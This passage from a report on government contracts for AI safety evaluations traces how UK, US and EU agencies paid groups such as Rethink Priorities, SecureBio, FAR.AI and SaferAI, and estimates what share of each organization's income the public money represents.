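Rethink Priorities also had experience selling research, and it worked with 84 clients in 2025. The named clients include the Gates Foundation, the Packard Foundation and Open Philanthropy. This blurs the distinction between philanthropy and earned income, since an organization can have dozens of paying clients and still depend on charitable foundations.

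### SaferAI and FutureHouse

AISI has also bought work from SaferAI, a nonprofit that started with money from donors close to effective altruism. In October 2025, SaferAI received a direct award of £63,542.92 to review AISI's methods for assessing risk, according to Find a Tender (2025). DSIT cited technical reasons for not holding a competition.

SaferAI had relevant experience from grading AI companies. Its position was slightly awkward, because it was a small nonprofit reviewing the methods of a government body that might hire it again. But the sum was modest, and AISI would have gained little from a reviewer that found nothing to criticize.

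FutureHouse, a San Francisco nonprofit that builds AI tools for biology, received a direct award of £235,084 in January 2024. AISI wanted "tool-enabled" biology evaluations, according to Find a Tender (2024). Such tests probably give a model access to software or databases as well as questions, which shows more realistically what it could help someone do. DSIT again decided that only one supplier could do the work.

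FutureHouse does not meet the origin criterion. It had opened only in November 2023, and its main backer was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt's philanthropy also supports METR, but his early funding of FutureHouse does not count as early funding from Open Philanthropy or its allies. AISI's award to FutureHouse for evaluations therefore should not be counted as public money for an organization of effective altruist origin.

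Awards like these are easy to miss. FutureHouse's notice is titled "235084", the price of the contract, and SaferAI's is titled "Justification", so a title search for "AI" or "evaluation" would find neither.

### Pattern Labs and RAND Europe

AISI bought similar work from quite different kinds of suppliers. Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, received a direct award in early 2024 for cyber evaluations and advice. The contract was initially worth £195,434 (Contracts Finder, 2024), and DSIT later raised it to £293,151. Rethink Priorities' first extension was also an increase of exactly 50%, so it was not special treatment.

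Pattern Labs won a second contract, worth £459,000, in September 2024. According to Contracts Finder (2024), the company was to plan a comprehensive set of evaluations for capabilities that could greatly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, design the tests, and advise AISI on using them.

RAND Europe is part of RAND, which began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces. Open Philanthropy has given RAND large grants for work on AI, but RAND had relied on government contracts for decades before Open Philanthropy existed. RAND Europe therefore does not meet the origin criterion.

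In January 2025 RAND Europe began a £692,955 contract for "human uplift" studies (Contracts Finder, 2025). These studies measure how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without one. Participants with different levels of skill were to attempt tasks that attackers might carry out in cyber incidents. A year later RAND Europe started a £348,959 contract to develop ways of monitoring AI risks in critical national infrastructure (Contracts Finder, 2026).

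DSIT's order form for the infrastructure contract, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), lists no key subcontractor, so RAND Europe was apparently expected to do most of the work itself. DSIT redacted the estimated charges from the form but published the contract's value in the award notice.

| Supplier | Work for AISI | Start | Value | How awarded | Effective altruist origin |
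|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Sets of evaluation tasks | January 2024 | £155,012, raised to £232,518 | Direct award | Yes |
| FutureHouse | Biology evaluations | January 2024 | £235,084 | Direct award | No |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluations and advice | February 2024 | £195,434, raised to £293,151 | Direct award | No, a company |
| Pattern Labs | Evaluations for catastrophic misuse | September 2024 | £459,000 | From approved list | No, a company |
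| Rethink Priorities | Capture the flag tests | December 2024 | £545,000 | From approved list | Yes |
| RAND Europe | Human uplift studies | January 2025 | £692,955 | From approved list | No |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Cyber and autonomy research and evaluations | July 2025 | £5,000,000 | From approved list, 18 bids | Yes |
| SaferAI | Review of risk assessment methods | October 2025 | £63,543 | Direct award | Yes |
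| RAND Europe | Risks to national infrastructure | January 2026 | £348,959 | From approved list | No |

Before July 2025, Rethink Priorities had earned about £778,000 from its two AISI contracts, and Pattern Labs, a company, had earned about £752,000 from AISI, if the published values are close to what AISI paid. AISI evidently did not need its suppliers to be nonprofits, and donations had not let nonprofits charge so little that companies could not compete.

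The July 2025 contract accounts for about £5 million of the £5.8 million total for organizations of effective altruist origin in the table. Without it, their total is about £840,000, compared with roughly £2 million for FutureHouse, Pattern Labs and RAND Europe. Other suppliers also received large sums. Contracts Finder (2025) lists a seven-week, £999,600 contract with SpecOpsInc, a supplier in Seattle, for test tasks with automated grading and measurements of how well humans perform.

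### The fund that Smarter Society administered

AISI also paid for evaluations through an intermediary. In October 2024 it gave Smarter Society, a small British company, a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations. Stotles, a commercial site that tracks public contracts, lists it as *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration*.

The contract was meant "to massively increase the number of evaluations" AISI could run, according to Contracts Finder (2025). AISI also mentioned its research into whether models refuse harmful requests and how attackers get around those refusals. The contract ran until 31 March 2025 and could be worth anywhere from nothing to £5.3 million. Five months of administration alone would hardly cost £2.3 million, so most of the money was probably meant for the people and organizations that built the evaluations. The notice does not name any of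 them or give Smarter Society's fee.

Some of them may have won bounties from a program that AISI ran in the same months. The AI Security Institute's *Opening our dangerous capabilities evaluation and agent scaffoldings bounty* invited individuals and organizations to build tests of how well models act on their own. AISI also wanted to buy or license "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and recover from errors. The announcement does not mention Smarter Society, but the program had much the same purpose as the fund, and its submission deadline was 15 March 2025, two weeks before the contract ended.

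Applicants first submitted an evaluation design, which AISI's technical staff reviewed. Those who passed received £2,000 for computing costs and built the evaluation with feedback from AISI. AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, with more for exceptional work.

If the fund paid for the bounties, its money was probably divided into many small payments. Before Smarter Society's fee, £2.3 million would pay for about 150 tasks at £15,000 each, or more than 750 at £3,000. A nonprofit could have submitted several tasks, but it would have needed a great many to change its finances. £15,000 was about 0.1% of METR's revenue in 2024. The fund could also have paid for larger projects outside the bounty program, and one award of a few hundred thousand pounds would have mattered much more to a small organization than a few bounties.

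AISI thanked METR for "guidance and help" with the bounty program. That help could be connected with the British public money that METR lists among its sources of support, but AISI's announcement does not mention a payment to METR.

DSIT's monthly lists of payments above £25,000 should include its payments to Smarter Society, but not Smarter Society's payments to others. A recipient's accounts might not identify the money as public either, since they could record it as a fee from a private company. Every calculation of the public share of these nonprofits' income may therefore leave out some public money. The money was also harder to follow because DSIT didn't publish the notice until 9 October 2025, more than six months after the contract had ended.

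AISI also used an intermediary for the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It planned a £720,000 contract, listed on Find a Tender, for an organization to hire and pay the report's technical writers, editors and designers from May 2025 to March 2026. The final recipients are mostly individuals, some of whom may work at the nonprofits that AISI pays for evaluations. Fees paid to them personally would not appear in their employers' accounts.

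## The US biology evaluation contract: SecureBio

In August 2025 the US agency NIST signed agreements with five outside suppliers to develop tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. One supplier was SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its agreement has a ceiling of $3 million, but the only known order under it is for $331,800.

### SecureBio's origins

Kevin Esvelt founded SecureBio in 2022 to reduce the risk of catastrophic pandemics. Esvelt is a biologist who invented the CRISPR gene drive, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a wild population. SecureBio's first projects had little to do with AI. It wrote software that screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, looked for new pathogens in wastewater, and studied the safety of a germ-killing form of ultraviolet light. SecureBio said in comments to NIST that it expanded into AI because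 the technology was advancing so fast.

The AI team nearly ran out of money. Its work cost about $700,000 every six months, and in January 2024 SecureBio could pay for it from core funds only until March or April, according to *Call notes with SecureBio* by SoGive, a group that advises donors. Contractors did much of the work, so SecureBio could scale it back and restart it when money arrived.

Open Philanthropy is the largest early donor on record. Cause IQ's *Securebio* lists $1,420,937 from Good Ventures, which funded Open Philanthropy's grants. It also lists $1.16 million from the Aphorism Foundation and $548,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity close to effective altruism through which entrepreneurs donate. Open Philanthropy also recommended $570,000 for a project on early warning of pathogens. Without the Aphorism money, these grants total about $2.5 million, or a third of SecureBio's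 income in 2022 and 2023. SecureBio probably meets the origin criterion, but the public records aren't enough to confirm it because many of the other donors are unnamed.

### What a biology evaluation consists of

SecureBio's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. For example, a test-taker might see a cell culture that has gone wrong and have to say what to change. Textbooks cover little of this know-how, which people usually learn by working in a laboratory. A model that can supply it may remove an obstacle for someone who wants to grow a dangerous virus and has no experienced colleague to ask.

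Once the questions are written, experts have to check that the answers are right, and other experts have to take the test so that a model's score can be compared with theirs. Someone also has to run the test on each new model and explain the result to officials who aren't virologists.

SecureBio makes the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test available to regulators, companies' safety teams and academic researchers, so a government can get the test without commissioning it. A government that hires SecureBio is more likely to want new tests, private ones, or help using the existing ones. It also benefits from expertise that others paid to build, including the AI Safety Fund, which supported the test's development.

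SecureBio keeps several of its tests private, including one on molecular biology and one on human pathogens. It has also moved from asking AI models questions to giving them tasks. ABC-Bench tests whether AI agents can carry out parts of a biological project, and ABLE tests whether they can use specialized AI models to redesign viral proteins. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), two of SecureBio's leaders, reported in a review of the previous year in *SecureBio AI* that agents increasingly managed the tasks in ABC-Bench. In ABLE, they wrote, agents used the protein design tools well but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a project with many steps.

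None of these scores translates directly into a risk, and Mueller and Donoughe call it an open question how benchmark performance relates to real-world danger. A laboratory uplift study is a more direct method. The Frontier Model Forum is paying for a large one with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, in which some novices have an AI model and others only the internet. Such studies are expensive. Even RAND Europe's British contract for uplift studies on cyberattacks, which need no laboratory, was worth more than twice as much as SecureBio's American order, so the order is more likely to cover questions or computer-based tasks than a large laboratory study.

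### How a basic ordering agreement works

NIST and SecureBio signed a basic ordering agreement. In this type of agreement, an agency and a supplier agree in advance on the kind of work and on how they will set prices and place orders, but the agency owes the supplier nothing until it places an order.

Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* explains that agencies use these agreements when they expect to need a service but don't yet know the amount, timing or price. That suits AI testing, because the amount of work depends on which models companies release and what those models can do. It works less well for the supplier, because a nonprofit can't hire virologists based on an agreement that may never lead to an order.

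NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities of AI* (2025) lists the other four suppliers: the large research nonprofit Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, and Signature Science. SecureBio appears to be the only one of the five that started with money from Open Philanthropy or its allies.

The five suppliers probably share the $3 million ceiling. NIST announced all five agreements in one notice with a single "Total Agreement Ceiling Value", and Signature Science (2025) wrote that US CAISI would issue orders "under a $3M ceiling". But Federal Compass lists $3 million against SecureBio's agreement alone, and NIST did not explicitly rule out a separate ceiling for each supplier, which would bring the total to $15 million. If the suppliers share the ceiling, SecureBio's order leaves about $2.7 million for all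 five. An equal division would give each supplier $600,000, and SecureBio has already received more than half of that.

The agreements began with one year, from 18 August 2025 to 17 August 2026, and NIST can extend them for up to four more. According to NIST's notice, the $3 million ceiling covers the first year and all extensions, an average of $600,000 a year over the full five years.

NIST placed its order with SecureBio on 17 October 2025, two months after signing the agreement, and committed $331,800, or 11% of the ceiling. *SECUREBIO INC*, an entry in Sweetspot's directory of government contractors, still listed this as SecureBio's only federal award in late May 2026. It is unclear whether NIST has placed any orders since then or extended the agreement in August 2026.

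### Other federal awards

NIST hired Analygence, a commercial firm in Maryland, to develop tasks for evaluating models' cyber capabilities. The one-year order, worth up to $2,095,338, began in September 2025. HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts, lists an obligation of $813,700, about two and a half times SecureBio's.

Nonprofits could not compete for that order because NIST reserved it for small businesses, which federal contracting rules require to operate for profit. NIST also limited it to firms that already held places on a NIST contract for cybersecurity services, and two of them bid. In Britain, by contrast, Rethink Priorities could join AISI's list of approved suppliers and compete against companies for cyber work. An American nonprofit with the same skills would have had to work as a subcontractor, and HigherGov lists no subcontracts under Analygence's order.

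Other nonprofits of effective altruist origin may have federal money for AI testing or research. METR's known public funding is British and European, but research grants and subcontracts can be hard to spot, especially if their titles don't mention AI. SecureBio's federal order is prominent but small, worth less than half as much as Rethink Priorities' capture-the-flag contract with AISI.

### The order and SecureBio's income

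SecureBio's income grew from $4.3 million in 2023 to $7.3 million in 2024, according to Impala's *SECUREBIO INC*, a summary of the nonprofit's tax returns. Contributions made up 93% of the 2024 total, and none of it came from government grants. The 2024 return was the latest available in the autumn of 2026, according to Grantable's *Securebio Inc*, so no total was available for the year NIST placed its order.

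The order equals 4.5% of SecureBio's 2024 income. That percentage may be a little low, because multi-year grants can inflate a single year's income. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records a grant of $4 million over three years in November 2024. If SecureBio recorded the full grant in 2024, it accounted for more than half of that year's income. Counting only a third of it would raise the order's share to about 7%. But SecureBio's AI team tripled during 2025, so the organization's budget has probably grown since 2024 and the order's share has probably shrunk.

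The order looks more significant compared with the AI team's costs. At the team's early 2024 rate of spending, it would have paid for almost three months of work. The number of staff has since tripled, and if costs have too, the order would pay for about one month.

Larger orders would make little difference. If NIST spent the whole $3 million on SecureBio, evenly over five years, SecureBio would receive $600,000 a year, or about 8% of its 2024 income. For comparison, Coefficient Giving expected its biosecurity team to direct more than $100 million in 2026.

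SecureBio's known sources of money since 2024 are as follows, from largest to smallest, with the undisclosed sums at the end.

| Source | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $4,000,000 over three years | November 2024 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | $3,430,000 | February 2025 | Detecting new pathogens |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,500,000 | 2025 | SecureDNA, the DNA screening project |
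| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $754,000 | 2025 | General support |
| NIST | $331,800 | October 2025 | Biology evaluations |
| Customers, probably AI companies | $326,249 | 2024 | Services |
| AI Safety Fund | Not published | 2025 | AI agents, operational security and other research |
| AI companies | Not published | 2025 | Licences and evaluation projects |

The four philanthropic grants total about $9.7 million, 29 times the federal order. Open Philanthropy gave more than three quarters of that. Not all of the money supports work on AI. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* shows that the $3.43 million grant is for the wastewater program, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists SecureDNA as a separate organization for which SecureBio receives the money. The Fund's figures are recommendations, some of which may not become grants.

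Even without those two grants, philanthropy provided far more than the government. The $4 million general support grant pays SecureBio $1.3 million a year for three years, and each year's payment is four times the federal order. Mueller and Donoughe credit a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving with letting the AI team hire and plan further ahead. They may mean the $4 million grant or a newer one whose size is not public.

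### Selling to AI companies

Companies were probably paying SecureBio before any government did. Its service income rose from $18,529 in 2023 to $326,249 in 2024, the year before NIST's order. SecureBio (2026) described its part in a European Commission contract as its second major government contract for biology evaluations, after the American one. Its 2024 customers were therefore private, most likely AI companies, unless it had a smaller government contract earlier.

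In 2025 SecureBio began licensing its evaluations to several of the leading AI companies, which lets it sell the use of the same test more than once. If a test cost $300,000 to build and each company paid $100,000 a year to use it, three customers would cover the cost in the first year, and their renewals could help pay for the next test. NIST's order, by contrast, pays for a particular piece of work, and SecureBio needs another order to be paid again. Mueller and Donoughe call licensing a more durable model, but they give no prices.

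Licensing is also limited because there are few possible customers, and a test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right or have seen the answers in training. SecureBio would then have to build a harder test before the licences came up for renewal.

AI companies also fund SecureBio indirectly through the AI Safety Fund, which gave it several grants in 2025. One was part of the round that the Frontier Model Forum announced that December. If that grant was close to the round's average, it was larger than NIST's order. Part of the fund's money is philanthropic, so counting the grants entirely as company money would overstate how far SecureBio has diversified its funding.

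On this evidence, companies had done more than governments to diversify SecureBio's income by the end of 2025, though neither came close to replacing its main donors. The tax return for 2025 should give a better idea of the difference between company and government income. It will report NIST's payments and most company fees together as program service revenue, but NIST can't have paid more than $331,800 under its one order, so most of any amount above that would be from companies. Licence fees might appear separately, as royalties.

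Income from companies creates a conflict of interest that NIST's money does not. SecureBio assesses some models before release and also helps make models safer. It has given companies lists of dangerous biological topics, which they used to remove material from training data. If SecureBio later tests one of those models, it is partly checking its own work. SecureBio follows published assessment principles that build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

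SecureBio also has ties to its government customer. It advised NIST on AI policy before the agency hired it, and SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* mentions the organization's membership in a NIST consortium on AI safety. In 2025, SecureBio briefed US CAISI staff who work on biology standards. These ties raise the same conflict of interest as Apollo's advice to officials, but US CAISI would struggle to write good standards without consulting people who know how to test models.

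Governments have a reason to pay for tests that companies would not buy. A developer that does not care about biological misuse has no reason to license an evaluation to test its own models. In 2026 SecureBio released BioTIER, a set of prompts that measures how reliably models refuse dangerous requests about biology. Some of the worst results came from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Even the best of these refused fewer than half of the prompts on dangerous topics, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. Their developers are unlikely to pay for that finding, so the money for it has to come from philanthropists or governments.

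## The European Commission's AI safety tender: FAR.AI and SaferAI

SecureBio won its second government contract from the European Commission, as part of a consortium led by FAR.AI. The contract is part of a €9.08 million tender for outside help in judging how dangerous the most advanced AI models are. Evaluations mostly inform officials in Britain and the United States, but the Commission's AI Office can also use them to enforce a law.

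### Why the AI Office buys tests

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and puts extra duties on the providers of the most advanced ones. The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

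The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, links the purchase to three articles of the AI Act. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether companies comply, and Article 92 lets it evaluate their models. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. According to the notice, the AI Office wants contractors to help with these tasks, especially assessing risks.

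If the AI Office tells a company that its model is too dangerous, the company may go to court, so the Office needs good evidence. The company's own tests are not independent. Public tests are easier to obtain, but the answers may end up in a model's training data. The Commission therefore asked for new tests that only it would hold and for help using public ones.

Any regulator will find it difficult to hire people to build such tests. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft the Act, warned that member states were short of money and were losing technical experts to better-paying technology companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The AI Office recruits from the same pool as the national authorities Zenner was describing. A contract lets it use a specialist team for a few years without matching an AI company's salaries.

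### The six lots

The Commission divided the tender into six lots and let suppliers bid for each separately. Five cover particular risks, and the sixth covers software and cloud infrastructure for testing AI agents. The maximum values below come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* and add up to the total in its title.

| Lot | Subject | Maximum value | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
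| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8m | Consortium led by FAR.AI |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2m | Not known |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8m | Not confirmed, possibly METR or a group that includes it |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2m | Leader not known; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2m | Technopolis Group and partners |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08m | Not known |

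"Harmful manipulation" covers models that use persuasion or deceptive advice to harm people. Sociotechnical risks are broader effects on society, such as discrimination or threats to free speech.

If METR's contract on loss of control came from Lot 3, organizations of effective altruist origin have a leading or significant role in lots worth up to €3.6 million, about 40% of the total.

The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). It is a small budget for monitoring some of the world's richest companies. If every lot lasts three years, the Commission will spend at most about €3 million a year on all six. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, about 33 times the value of the whole tender.

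### What the Lot 1 consortium has to deliver

FAR.AI announced the Lot 1 award in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) SecureBio and SaferAI are its partners. The three subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. The tender notice sets out the same main tasks for all five risk lots, though their scope varies:

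- workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds
- new evaluations that are private to the Commission
- adaptation of existing public evaluations to fit the risk model
- a standard procedure and report template for assessing risk
- complex evaluations on request, such as red-teaming and uplift studies
- regular briefings on new models, risks and safeguards

The workshops come first because a test score means little without a risk model. A risk model for biological weapons might list the steps from obtaining a pathogen to releasing it, and estimate how much an AI model could help an attacker with each one. The consortium and the AI Office can then set a threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through a step that normally requires laboratory experience. The evaluations test whether a model has reached that threshold.

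FAR.AI specializes in red-teaming, which means attacking a model's safeguards to see whether it will give help it should refuse. SaferAI works on governance and risk modeling, and GovAI works on threat modeling. Nemesys Insights contributes knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Equistamp builds the software for the evaluations.

SecureBio has four tasks of its own. It will fit existing tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework and write new ones for biological threats that existing tests miss. It will also check the tests' quality, partly by measuring how well human experts do on them, and build software that makes it easier to test each new model in the same way.

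The budget is tight for this amount of work. A contract as large as RAND Europe's British one for uplift studies would use more than two fifths of the Lot 1 maximum. The consortium can therefore afford very few large studies, and to run more it would have to make them much smaller or find other funding.

### Dividing €1.8 million among six organizations

Split equally among the six organizations, the €1.8 million would give each €100,000 a year for three years, or about $118,000 a year at the exchange rate of early February 2026. After overheads, that would pay for roughly one experienced researcher at each organization.

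FAR.AI and SecureBio did not publish the contract's price or how the consortium's members divide the money. The €1.8 million is best treated as a ceiling, because the consortium may have offered a lower price to win and the Commission may request fewer of the complex evaluations than the budget allows.

An equal split is also unlikely, because the leader usually has extra work managing the contract and reporting to the customer. Subcontractors often have a narrow task and a small share to match. SecureBio's four tasks look like a large part of the biological work, but chemical, radiological and nuclear threats need specialists too. In one plausible division, FAR.AI would receive 35%, SecureBio 25%, SaferAI 16% and each subcontractor 8%. SaferAI would then get €96,000 a year, close to an equal share, and FAR.AI would get €210,000.

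If the Commission pays the whole group through FAR.AI, FAR.AI's accounts might show up to €600,000 a year in income, including the other members' shares.

### FAR.AI's income

FAR.AI had revenue of $24.3 million in 2024, triple the 2023 figure, according to Siviq. Contributions made up $23.3 million of that, and FAR.AI reported none of it as government grants. It earned another $429,091 from services, and the rest was investment income.

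Some of the earned revenue may have come from governments, since FAR.AI's tax return mentions partnerships with "government-led AI security initiatives". The earned revenue could also include fees from AI companies and from users of FAR.AI's coworking space in Berkeley. Even if all of it came from governments, public money made up at most 1.8% of FAR.AI's revenue in 2024, provided that FAR.AI classified its grants correctly.

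FAR.AI had less than the $24.3 million for its own work. Open Philanthropy gave it $12 million to make grants to other researchers, according to *Grantmaking*, the web page of FAR.AI's grant program. FAR.AI probably recorded most or all of that sum in 2024, because its donor-restricted assets rose by $13.4 million that year. It passed on only $1.46 million that year. Without the $12 million, its revenue would have been about $12.3 million.

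The table estimates FAR.AI's public share by adding possible EU income to both figures, ignoring any money from other governments. The last row is an upper limit that FAR.AI can't reach, because the other members of both consortia would then receive nothing.

| FAR.AI's assumed EU income | Amount per year | Share of all revenue | Share without the $12m for regranting |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equal sixth of Lot 1 | €100,000 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
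| Half of Lot 1 | €300,000 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| All of Lots 1 and 4 | €1,000,000 | 4.6% | 8.8% |

The true share is probably nearer the top of the table and falling, because FAR.AI's philanthropic income has kept growing. It secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and planned to grow its research team from 15 people to more than 30. The commitments are about 14 times the Lot 1 ceiling, though some may cover several years.

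The announcement names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. FAR.AI calls this "diversified funding" and says it will help the organization withstand changes in the funding environment. None of the five is a government. Some of their money comes from the same sources, because Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, both back the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI gave no amounts for individual funders, so the announcement does not show whether FAR.AI depends less on Coefficient Giving than before.

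Tax records don't settle the question either. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* lists grants of $31.5 million to FAR.AI from 2022 to 2025. About four fifths came through two charities, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants. Each charity's tax return lists the charity itself as the giver and omits the donor.

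Grantable lists only $1.4 million directly from Good Ventures, but FAR.AI attributes $12 million to Open Philanthropy for regranting alone. Most of that $12 million probably came through a donor-advised fund, so counting only the grants under Good Ventures' name would greatly understate its giving.

### SaferAI's income

SaferAI is much smaller, and its finances are harder to find. According to an undated description on Manifund, SaferAI's founder and executive director, Siméon Campos, was not drawing a salary and lived on other grants. SaferAI's leaders planned to use the next $300,000 to put Campos on the payroll, hire machine learning researchers and research assistants, and give part-time senior staff more work. They estimated that SaferAI could use more than €2 million in additional funding.

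The description does not give SaferAI's total income or list its main donors, so the public share of its income can only be estimated from assumptions. Its budget at the time was probably well below €1 million, since $300,000 would have made such a difference to its staffing, but it may have grown a good deal since then. The table shows the share of SaferAI's income that Lot 1 would provide for three possible budgets.

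| SaferAI's total annual income | €50,000 a year from Lot 1 | €100,000 a year | €200,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.5m | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| €1m | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| €2m | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |

A sum that is small for FAR.AI could therefore make SaferAI substantially state-funded. SaferAI's income is €0.5 million, so €200,000 a year would make the Commission one of its main funders, and perhaps the largest. The same amount would be about 1% of FAR.AI's 2024 revenue. If FAR.AI had won all six lots at their maximum values and kept all the money, only about 13% of its revenue would have come from the EU.

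Other small contracts would have a similar effect. SaferAI's British contract was worth about €73,000, so a similar contract every year would bring in almost three quarters as much as an equal share of Lot 1.

SaferAI might not be financially secure even if a large share of its funding were public. The Commission pays for work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but SaferAI would still need donors to fund its grading of how AI companies manage risk. If the EU contract paid for two of its five researchers, for example, losing its donors would leave SaferAI with two researchers and not enough money for an office or a director. The contract would reduce its dependence on philanthropy more if the price included a generous share of those overheads.

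If SaferAI raised an extra €2 million a year from donors, a public share of 20% would fall to 4% without any change in the contract.

### Working for a regulator and for the companies it regulates

*From Discovery to Deployment*, an article by FAR.AI, describes the EU work as a complement to its work with AISI and a NIST consortium. FAR.AI also tests models for AI companies, and the article says it has red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-5. The AI Office might therefore ask FAR.AI to assess a model made by one of FAR.AI's clients. After a harsh assessment, the developer could face a fine and FAR.AI could lose it as a client.

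FAR.AI limits this conflict by accepting no more than 10% of its annual revenue from for-profit AI developers, under the consulting policy in *We are committed to transparency*. It also promises to disclose the proportion it receives. The cap is stricter than Apollo Research's policy of charging a fair price with no stated limit, but looser than METR's refusal to take the companies' money.

Because the cap is a percentage of total revenue, it rises with donations. In 2024 it would have allowed FAR.AI to earn up to $2.4 million from AI companies, more than the Lot 1 ceiling of about $2.1 million for all six organizations over three years. Half of that allowance would have come from counting the $12 million that FAR.AI received to give to other researchers. Its actual income from companies was at most $429,091, its total income from services.

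FAR.AI's confidentiality agreements could also cause problems, because they often prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models. Its staff might learn that a safeguard fails while working privately for a company, and then test the same model for the AI Office. FAR.AI says it may go to "appropriate oversight bodies when warranted", which leaves it some room to warn the regulator. The Commission could reduce the problem by having another member of the consortium test such a model.

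Under the policy, FAR.AI charges companies market rates where practical but offers discounts to governments and may work for them for free. There is no sign of how it priced Lot 1. If it bid below cost, its donors are paying for part of the EU's enforcement of the AI Act. This would help the Commission get more from a tight budget, but the contract would be a poor replacement for philanthropy because FAR.AI would need donations to carry it out.

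SaferAI has a different conflict, because it publishes critical grades of AI companies and now helps set the thresholds that the AI Office may use against them. A company could complain that one of its public critics helped set those thresholds. But the AI Office makes the final decisions, and people who have studied companies' risk management closely are likely to have opinions about it.

### Why small nonprofits rarely bid

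In the summer of 2025, a procurement adviser posted *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* on forums that AI safety researchers read. The adviser wrote that AI safety groups were not applying for EU tenders and that the same standard consultants won "by default". In the adviser's view, these consultants knew the paperwork thoroughly but understood little about AI.

The adviser had a commercial interest in this message. The post offered free help from the adviser's procurement company, and a nonprofit that wins its first contract this way may pay for help with the next one. The adviser had worked in the field for just over a year and gave no figures on who had bid for or won earlier tenders.

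Still, the practical obstacles in the post are believable. The adviser recommended that an organization with fewer than 15 people find a partner, and thought that one with 15 to 50 might manage alone. Every bidder would need at least one significant project as a reference, which is a hard requirement for new organizations to meet. FAR.AI had 22 employees in 2024, and SecureBio had its agreement with NIST in place a week before the bids were due. By joining them, SaferAI could take part in a contract that it would have struggled to win alone.

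Bidding also costs money that a nonprofit may never get back. Suppose a bid takes €20,000 of staff time and one bid in five succeeds, so the organization spends €100,000 on bidding for each contract it wins. If its share of that contract is €300,000 over three years, bidding takes a third of it. A large consultancy can spread these costs over dozens of bids and reuse much of the text. A small nonprofit has to take researchers away from their work, and its donors may not want to pay for bids that fail.

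The tender's timing made it harder to bid. The Future of Life Institute had told its newsletter readers in the spring that the tender was coming, but bids were due on 25 August, in the middle of Europe's holiday season. The adviser's webinar for finding partners took place on 18 August, so a group that started there had only a week to prepare a bid.

The results contradict the claim that AI safety groups were not applying, at least for this tender. FAR.AI and its partners must have submitted their bid by the deadline. A bid from six organizations takes time to prepare, so they had probably begun before they could have read the post. METR may have bid for Lot 3 as well.

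Lot 5 fits the adviser's account better, because the winner, Technopolis Group, is a consultancy. Discrimination and freedom of speech are also further from the usual work of AI safety groups than biological weapons are. But Technopolis Group had already helped the AI Office prepare the first code of practice for general-purpose models, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). Its partners are the Dutch research organization TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult and Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford are also taking part.

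The number of bids for each lot is not public, so even Technopolis may have faced strong competition. The winners of Lots 2 and 6 would be a useful further test, since both companies and nonprofits build cyber evaluations and testing software. None of this shows whether the adviser was right about earlier tenders.

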